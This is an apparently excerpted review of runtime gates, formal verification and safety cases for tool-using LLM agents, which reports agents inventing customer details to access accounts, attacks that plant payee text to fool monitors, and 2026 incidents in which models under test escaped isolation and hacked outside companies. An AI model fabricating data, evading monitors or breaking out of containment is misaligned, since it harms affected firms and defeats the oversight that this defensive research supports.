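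*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose monitor for a version of temporal logic that can express time limits and rules that apply to every payee or file. The study replayed recordings from AgentDojo and STAC instead of running agents. STAC is a set of 483 attacks, each built from tool calls that look harmless individually.

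*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the agent takes any action. The language model writes its plan as a small program that states which tool to call next and under what conditions. The verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the policy, gives each tool valid inputs and never gets stuck. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels an airline booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown part of the journey. If the proof fails, the model receives the reason and can retry up to eight times. A gate still checks each call during the task, because the model may depart from its plan or the proof may be incomplete. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan what else it could do.

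A verified plan also helps with duties that a gate alone cannot enforce. One rule in the Soteria tests requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards. In advance, He and colleagues prove that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and at the end they check for unfinished duties. A plan for making a payment could likewise include a request for the bank's confirmation on every path, but it could not guarantee a reply.

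### What the designs achieved

The AgentSpec and Agent-C results below are for open-weight models on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Conformance is the share of runs without a rule violation. Kamath and colleagues, not AgentSpec's developers, ran the tests that produced the AgentSpec figures.

| Design | Safety result | Effect on the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
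| No guardrail | 38% conformance | Qwen3-32B completes 26% of shop tasks within the rules |
| AgentSpec | 82% conformance | 37% |
| Agent-C | 100% conformance | 53% |
| Tether, two coding benchmarks | Blocks 100% of in-scope attacks | Blocks 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs |
| Temporal monitor, AgentDojo recordings | Flags 70% of successful attacks | Flags 29% of harmless runs |
| Soteria, three benchmarks | 100% conformance | 1.7 times as many safe successes as the best alternative |

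A perfect score confirms only that the gate works as designed if the evaluators look for violations with the same rules that the gate enforces. He et al. wrote their rules with a language model's help and checked them by hand, but still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results. They report zero violations of the corrected rules.

Tether's 100% result applies only to attacks whose steps it can trace. It can recognise and block contact with databases and background services but cannot follow data through them. It also cannot stop an attack that breaks no data-flow rule, such as a well-formed code change that makes a program do the wrong thing.

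AgentSpec's figure depends on its hand-written rules and on the test. When He and colleagues ran AgentSpec on four newer models, conformance ranged from 47% to 93%.

The temporal monitor's weak result is due more to the recordings than to the logic. One of its rules requires approval before any payment, but the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rule flags every payment. On the banking tasks, this catches 97% of successful attacks but also flags 79% of harmless runs. A firm that used the rule to block actions could make almost no payments. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using these general rules only to select runs for human review.

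Rules that check the source of a payee's details were better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work, but they had a new weakness. By planting one line of text containing the payee's details, an attacker could defeat a simple version in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this weakness by accepting a payee only if the details came from the specific lookup that should have supplied them. For the assistant, that could mean accepting an account number from the firm's supplier register but never from an email.

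### The verifier tax

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues for measuring task success as well as harm, because a gate that declines every action prevents all harm. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured both over 2,970 τ-bench runs. They compared an agent that acts directly with one that plans each step and submits it to a verifier. The verifier was the same language model, given a prompt containing the policy. It could reject a proposal up to three times, after which the agent's last proposal went ahead anyway.

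With the model GPT-OSS-20B on shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals that broke the rules. Yet the agent completed only 0.6% of its tasks both correctly and without a violation. It is easy to conclude that gates stop agents from doing their work, but the full results do not support this:

| Model and tasks | Correct, no verifier | Correct, with verifier | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct and safe, with verifier |
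|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without a verifier, and adding one changed it little or raised it slightly. Rejections alone also caused few runs to fail. Among runs with planning and verification, those with rejections but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those with neither rejections nor tool errors.

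Safe success stayed low mostly because agents invented information. When a simulated customer declined to identify himself, one agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, gained access to an account and completed the task. GPT-OSS-20B invented such details in 93.7% of its shop runs.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the 94.1%. It implies violations in at least 625 runs that had a verifier. If those violations got through a verifier that stopped 94.1% of all attempts, it must have rejected about 10,000 proposals. But Sah and colleagues count only 2,414 rejection episodes in the whole study, nearly all with a single rejection. So either the verifier missed most of the invented details and the 94.1% excludes them, or the audit counted attempts that the verifier had blocked. In the second case, the true rate of safe success would be higher than reported.

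The increase in token use is the better-supported part of the tax. The agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent that acted directly, though some of that increase comes from the added planning step rather than the verifier.

### Gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that gates can help an agent finish its work. They tested four gates, small programs that contain no language model, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The airline's booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's written policy forbids. If an agent cancels a booking it should have kept, it sees no error, but the final database is wrong and the task fails. Such silent errors made up 78% of the failures they observed. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still complete the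 task correctly.

With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a larger repeat with new random seeds, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result was not repeated, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Nearly all the improvement came from the gate that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. It fired 161 times and was right every time. Another of the four gates was right only 5% of the times it fired, so a firm should measure each gate separately. The gates added little on the shop tasks because the shop's tools already reject forbidden requests.

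Soteria's results support the same conclusion. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria's safe success rate was 88% on the airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternative, and 90% on the shop tasks, compared with 47%. On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and terminals, whether Soteria is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. Opus without a guardrail completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation.

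It is unclear how much of this comes from the verified plans. On the airline tasks, adding the gate to an agent that already had verified plans raised safe success from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. Before He and colleagues added reusable sub-plans and the gate, proving the plans correct had raised it by two percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and not at all for Gemini. They did not test the gate without a plan. The competing systems let violations through, so they may not have enforced the same rules.

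Planning also makes conversations more expensive, because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. For Opus on the airline tasks, the cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

The positive and negative studies differ too much to compare directly. Sah and colleagues used small models and a fallible verifier, while Reddy and colleagues used exact checks against the database. This difference suggests using exact checks on the assistant's actions wherever the rule allows them, and keeping a model as judge for rules such as the one on personal data.

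Stronger models still need their actions checked. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before they take a consequential action. The best of ten combinations of model and agent software succeeded in 67.2% of cases. It scored 97.7% on the part of the test that graded only the agent's decision, but between 60% and 66% on the parts that also graded the steps leading to the action. An agent can therefore reach the right decision without making the check that would justify acting on it.

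### How strong the evidence is

In their 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medicine, to rate the evidence for the field's nine main claims. They gave seven the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain. They consider the verifier tax the most consequential finding they reviewed, but note that nobody has replicated it.

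The rating applies to measurements, such as how many tasks an agent completes behind a gate. It does not weaken a proof that a particular gate enforces a particular cap, because a proof needs no replication. Dantas and colleagues also found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%.

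The review itself has limits. One person screened the studies, although three authors later repeated a search and largely agreed. The main search ended in May 2026, before the study by Reddy and colleagues appeared. Their replication strengthens the evidence that gates can raise task success, but it used the same airline tasks and came from the same team. Nobody has yet shown a similar gain for an assistant that handles real email and payments.

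### Long tasks, many agents and changing tools

An exact rule is as reliable at the thousandth step as at the first. Ray shows that the time to check it grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipients on record, so a million recipients need about twice as many lookup steps as a thousand.

A fallible judge scales much worse to long runs. Suppose a firm wants at most a 1% chance of an unsafe run over 1,000 steps and divides this allowance equally among the steps. The judge may then miss only one violation in 100,000, and calibrating it takes at least 99,999 past violations. Ray's alternative calibrates on whole runs, which avoids dividing the allowance. In the best case, 99 runs are enough, but they have to resemble future runs, including how the agent reacts when the gate blocks it.

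Long tasks are also a problem for data labels. Tether keeps one label for everything the agent has read, and this label can only become more restrictive during a run. Under a similar rule, an assistant that opened one confidential file in the morning might be unable to email outsiders for the rest of the day. Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add an action that lowers a label, but someone would then have to decide when lowering it is safe. Soteria's plans cannot contain loops, so a plan cannot make the assistant keep checking the inbox until a supplier replies.

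An agent that works for months may act on stored facts that have gone out of date, such as a supplier's old account number. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proposes checking the facts an action depends on just before the agent acts. Checking every fact before every action would take too many resources, so the method weighs the resources a check needs against what it might reveal.

Agents that share a bank account need a shared record of payments. Suppose the assistant has paid a supplier £400 of a £1,000 cap, and two agents each propose another £500 at the same moment. If the gate checks both payments before recording either, each check gives a total of £900, and the supplier receives £1,400. The gate must therefore check and record each payment as one uninterruptible step. Messages between agents must also carry their labels. Otherwise one agent can read a customer's file and send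 a summary to a second agent, whose gate has no record of where the text came from. The τ-bench, AgentDojo and Toolathlon results come from agents working alone, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

Tools also change. If the bank adds a function for scheduled payments and the cap covers only the old function, the assistant can exceed the cap without breaking any written rule. Blocking every unknown tool until someone has written rules for it prevents this but causes some delay. Writing and checking the rules for Soteria took a few hours per benchmark.

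Matching tools to rules by name is risky. Kekatos and colleagues found that a keyword meant to detect approvals also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Tether is less prone to this problem because it observes what a command does.

A changed tool may also return data in a format a gate cannot read. Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to allow a call if the gate crashes, which avoids interrupting customers needlessly. For a gate that enforces a payment cap, blocking the call is safer. Soteria stops the whole task when a result contradicts the tool's stated behaviour, because the proof about the plan relied on that behaviour.

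## Combining the evidence and deciding whether it suffices

The firm's owner may have a proof about the payment program, a gate with measured error rates and a sample of checked emails. To decide whether the assistant can start work, the owner needs an argument that connects this evidence to the decision. Engineers call such an argument an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

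Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the argument must justify belief in a stated limit on how often failures occur. Work that makes a system more reliable doesn't count as assurance until someone can justify such a limit.

### A case for the assistant

Building the case takes four steps:

1. State the top claim, including where and for how long it applies. Here it is that the assistant is acceptable for one year's work at this firm.
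2. Split it into subclaims about the components and about how they interact, with a number wherever the owner can accept some failures.
3. Give the evidence for each subclaim, and write down what must be true for the evidence to support it.
4. Record every objection, with its answer or a note that nobody has answered it yet.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption | Recorded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
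| No account receives more than £5,000 in 24 hours | Proof about the payment program | The assistant has no other route to the bank | A thief can still collect £5,000 every day |
| The assistant pays only accounts that a person has confirmed by telephone | Exact check in the gate | The telephone number did not come from the invoice | Nobody has checked where staff find the number |
| The assistant sends nothing after its user revokes access | Proof about the gate, tests of the revocation signal | No second copy is running | The mail server may still deliver queued emails |
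| At most one email in 200,000 discloses personal data to a stranger | 30,000 real emails that people checked, without a disclosure | Next year's emails resemble these | The sample is too small and contains few attacks |
| The parts do no harm together that each avoids alone | 3,000 complete tasks with the gate in place | The tasks cover the ways the parts interact | The gate's messages may reach outsiders |

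The last row is the easiest to leave out. Suppose the gate blocks an invoice because the account has already received £4,900 that day, and returns this reason to the language model, which emails it to the sender. If the sender is the thief, he now knows that a bill for £100 will go through. No component broke its specification, because the gate enforced the cap and the email contained no personal data.

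Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst failures of complex systems to unforeseen interactions between components that worked as required. They often find that engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. For instance, the assistant's boundary should include the employee who telephones suppliers. Drawing the boundary more widely can reveal previously unrecognised hazards, as Jatho and colleagues (cited by Bloomfield and Rushby) found for a learned system that monitors prescriptions and for face recognition in criminal justice.

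A case also shows how much it relies on the learned component. The proof of the cap does not rely on the language model, while the subclaim about personal data relies on it heavily. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping this reliance low, because they think nobody can currently understand a learned component well enough to rule out faults in it.

### The arithmetic of doubt

A proof bounds the probability of failure only if its assumptions are true. If A means that they are, then

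P(failure) = P(failure | A) · P(A) + P(failure | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a proof limits failures to one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that an assumption is false. Without further evidence, the validator has to allow for certain failure in that case. The guaranteed bound is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 ≈ 1%,

which is 10,000 times weaker than the proof appears to offer. The table shows what would improve it.

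| Bound from the proof | Chance that the assumption is false | Chance of failure if it is false | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | Up to 100% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | Up to 100% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | Up to 100% | 0.1001% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | Up to 5% | 0.0501% |

Checking the assumption behind the proof helps much more than making the proof a thousand times stronger, which has almost no effect. A second safeguard also helps much more, provided it still works when the assumption is false.

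A 1% doubt about a shared assumption is uncertainty about a single fact, so it differs from a 1% failure rate. If 1,000 firms use the same assistant, a 1% failure rate means that about ten of them suffer a failure, whereas a 1% doubt about an assumption they all rely on means a 1% chance that all of them are exposed and a 99% chance that none is.

Trouble-free operation makes it less likely that an assumption is false only if a false assumption would soon cause trouble. If it would cause a failure on one day in a hundred, 300 days without a failure lower the probability that it is false from 1% to about 0.05%. But if the problem is a route around the gate that only a thief would use, the 300 days are weak evidence, because perhaps no thief has looked for it yet.

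Most proofs have several assumptions. For the cap, suppose the owner's advisers see a 1% chance that the assistant has another route to the bank, 0.5% that the bank sometimes executes a transfer twice, 0.2% that a second copy keeps its own log and 0.1% that the clock jumps. Adding these, as for component contracts, shows that the chance of at least one assumption being false is at most 1.8%.

A better clock could remove only 0.1 percentage points of this. The owner would do better to ask the bank for its own limit of £5,000 a day per account, which also guards against the other route and the second copy. If the bank's limit works nine times out of ten when any of those three assumptions fails, their combined share drops from 1.3% to 0.13%, and the total to 0.63%. The 0.5% for double transfers remains, because a fault in the bank's software could disable the bank's limit too.

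### Deciding on a narrower use

The owner decides whether 0.63% is low enough, ideally by setting a limit before seeing the result. If the owner can accept up to 1% for the cap, the evidence suffices for that subclaim, provided the advisers' percentages are reasonable.

The evidence is not enough for disclosures of personal data. The firm sends 20,000 emails a year, and the owner wants no more than one disclosure in ten years, or one in 200,000 emails. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 emails without a disclosure support only a limit of one in 10,000. Supporting the owner's limit would take 600,000 such emails, or 30 years of correspondence.

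The owner can narrow what the assistant is allowed to do instead of waiting. If a tenth of the emails go to people outside the approved list, an employee can read those, about eight each working day, before they are sent. The top claim then covers an assistant that pays invoices within the cap and drafts, but doesn't send, emails to people outside the list. The case also needs a new subclaim about how reliably the employee spots a disclosure.

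### Isolation failures in 2026

AI developers test whether their models can hack computers by running them in environments meant to have no connection to real targets. The argument that such a test is safe depends on the assumption that nothing the model does inside the environment can affect a system outside it. In 2026, this assumption turned out to be false at more than one company.

In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Anthropic announced the same month that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed a fourth case in September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI tightened its environments after July, but on 20 September a model in training again got past the isolation. OpenAI then stopped training and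 evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

A large developer runs many environments, so even a 1% chance of an isolation gap in each one is significant. With 100 environments and independent gaps, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A capable model may also search for gaps, so a flaw that ordinary software would never encounter can matter within hours.

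In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI similarly advises against relying on isolation alone for highly capable models. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. In the formula above, the escape attempts reduce the doubt about isolation, and the monitors reduce the chance of harm if isolation fails. Evidence from the escape attempts goes out of date quickly, because a stronger model may find a route that today's models missed. The monitors help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the isolation.

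The July incident also led OpenAI to decide publicly that its evidence did not suffice. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A team making such a decision should write down beforehand which results would let the run proceed, because pressure to end the delay may otherwise influence how it interprets them.

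### When the argument itself is biased

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who ran the experiment with 27 program versions, is a prominent critic of safety cases. She argues that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking once they have enough. She prefers to ask engineers how the system could cause harm. A standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

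The online essay *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* applies the same worry to AI, warning that building an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects safety cases to be valuable mainly because they make researchers think more clearly. Writing one made him consider problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

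Selective reporting can produce false confidence even when every reported result is true. A system that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. A team that runs 20 such batches has a 62% chance of at least one batch without a failure. If it reports only that batch, readers will take 3% as a cautious upper limit on the failure rate when it is the actual rate. To prevent this, the team can register each batch before running it and include all of them in the assurance case.

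Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a danger and respond to it in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing assurance cases. The team must search explicitly for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if they proved correct. It adds each defeater to the case and investigates it as seriously as the claim. The team then refutes the defeater, changes the system, or records the remaining doubt and explains why it is acceptable.

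One subclaim might be that the assistant pays only accounts a person has confirmed by telephone. A defeater is that the employee may call a number printed on the fraudulent invoice. Suppose the owner reviews 50 past confirmations and finds that employees called the number on the invoice in six of them. This confirms the defeater, so the owner changes the software to show only the number in the firm's supplier register. The owner then has to consider who can edit the register, and keeps looking for defeaters until no remaining doubt would change the decision.

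This only partly answers Leveson's objection. A team under pressure can fill the case with defeaters it knows how to refute, and a reader may then mistake a long list for a thorough one. It helps if the person searching for defeaters gains nothing from approval.

### Whether independent assessors help

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of auditor independence in a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

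The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also dealt with chimney smoke, which anyone with the right instrument can remeasure, and no such instrument exists for a language model's tendency to deceive. Still, the result suggests that it matters who selects and pays the assessor.

AI companies have only begun to let assessors inside. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length:

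| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
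| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, examined through the models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' team members and chooses which employees they may interview. Although the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, the published terms support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows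 its own safety commitments.

Under such terms, a reported fault is strong evidence because neither side had a reason to invent it. The company helped decide what the assessors could examine, so a report that finds no faults is weaker evidence. Apollo's right to explain how redactions limit its conclusions reduces this problem, since readers can at least see that something is missing.

Time limits also matter. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

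### What standards and company rules accept

None of the main documents that a validator might turn to in 2026 demands a mathematical proof:

| Document | Status | Role of proof | Role of statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-3, on analysing AI systems | Draft, revised in 2026 | One of several options | One of several options |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, on the robustness of neural networks | Draft of February 2026 | Outside its subject | Its whole subject |
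| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Guidance from 2024 | Optional | Accepted |
| UL 4600, on autonomous vehicles and other products | Published standard | Optional | Accepted within a required safety case |
| OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training | Company proposal of September 2026 | No requirement | Tests and monitoring provide most of the evidence |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation; evaluation includes statistical analysis and benchmarks. It specifies no single approach for all AI systems and presents these methods as a complement to testing. It also lists older standards for cars, railways and industrial equipment that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. ISO sent the draft back to its committee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is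 a revised version. A separate draft, BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), deals specifically with statistical methods.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, so it would not cover an aircraft that taxis unsupervised. Developers who follow it have to justify the training data and show that the model's performance carries over to new data and stays stable when inputs change slightly. Formal methods can provide part of this evidence.

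UL 4600 makes the assurance case compulsory. The developer has to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, respond to long lists of hazards and possible oversights, obtain an independent assessment and keep checking the argument against data from the road. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test, so a great deal depends on the assessor's judgement, and a weak argument can fail even if the vehicle passed every test.

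OpenAI's proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the documentation and its review. The documentation covers alignment training, isolation and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the team must have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem invalidates it.

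The compulsory dissent and individual vetoes respond directly to confirmation bias, but everyone involved works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. So they don't help the firm's owner decide whether to let the assistant pay invoices.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the reliance on listing risks, since a list can leave out the risk that matters.

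By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each stage of development. It has since proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards before any model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the thresholds.

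### What a change invalidates

A case describes one version of a system in one setting. After a change, the validator goes through the recorded assumptions and asks which of them the change could make false:

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the aircraft's camera network | Proofs about the fallback and the switch; the calculation of which estimates are dangerous | Proofs about the network, its measured error rates, the monitor's alarm thresholds |
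| New version of the assistant's language model | Proof of the cap; exact checks in the gate | The sample of emails, the judge's miss rate, tests against attacks, results for whole tasks |
| New tool, such as scheduled payments | Proof about the old payment function | The assumption that there is only one route to the bank; tests of how the parts interact |
| New operating conditions | Proofs whose assumptions still hold; failure rates for conditions that the system has already met | The overall failure rate; everything about conditions without data |

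Evidence that doesn't rely on the learned component behaving correctly stays valid when the model is retrained or replaced. This is a practical reason to base as much of the case as possible on it, since a provider may replace its language model several times a year. If the provider can change the model without notice, the firm should insist on a fixed version. Otherwise, the case may stop applying without anyone at the firm noticing.

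Repeating old tests may not be enough for a new model, which can also fail in ways they don't measure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole traces. It also recommends that evaluations match real use in the distribution and length of tasks.

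Some safety arguments stop being valid even though the system hasn't failed. In its plan for research on safety cases, the UK's AI Security Institute notes that evaluations can be enough while models lack the abilities needed to cause certain severe harms. Once a new version has those abilities, the developer needs a different argument, based on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

New operating conditions may need less work if the team recorded its results separately for each condition. The example aircraft fails once in 10,000 runs in clear light and once in 20 in low sun. At an airport with low sun 20% of the time instead of 5%, its failure rate would rise from 0.26% to

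0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1.0%.

The team can calculate this without new runs if the two rates are the same at both airports. If the new airport has snow, the old records contain no rate for snowy conditions.

A change in the surroundings counts even if nobody modifies the system. ISO/IEC gives the example of self-driving cars that developers tested among human drivers but that will increasingly share the road with other self-driving cars. Regular reviews can catch such slow changes. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

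### Reusing earlier proofs

When a change to a network invalidates a proof, parts of the old proof can still speed up the new one. Branch-and-bound verifiers spend much of their time finding which neurons to split on. IVAN, a tool Shubham Ugare and colleagues presented in 2023, records the splits from the original network's proof, drops those that did little to tighten the bounds, and starts from the rest when it verifies a slightly changed network.

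In the two-camera example, the verifier would start with the cases a ≥ b and b ≥ a instead of first trying to bound both at once. It still computes new bounds for each case, so a poor choice of old splits can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verification from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks. The changed networks were similar to the originals, for example versions with weights rounded to fewer digits. Full retraining can change the weights much more, and the old splits may then be of little use.

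Proofs about ordinary software can be easier to update, because a programmer usually changes only a few functions. For example, AI agents repaired the xv6 proof after each change.

When a new model version arrives, the owner can compare the payments it proposes with the old version's, as a solver compares two versions of a firm's Cedar rules. If the two versions each process 10,000 recorded invoices and propose different payments for 200 of them, an employee needs to examine only those 200, provided someone has already checked the old version's decisions. This comparison saves little work for emails, because two versions rarely write the same text.
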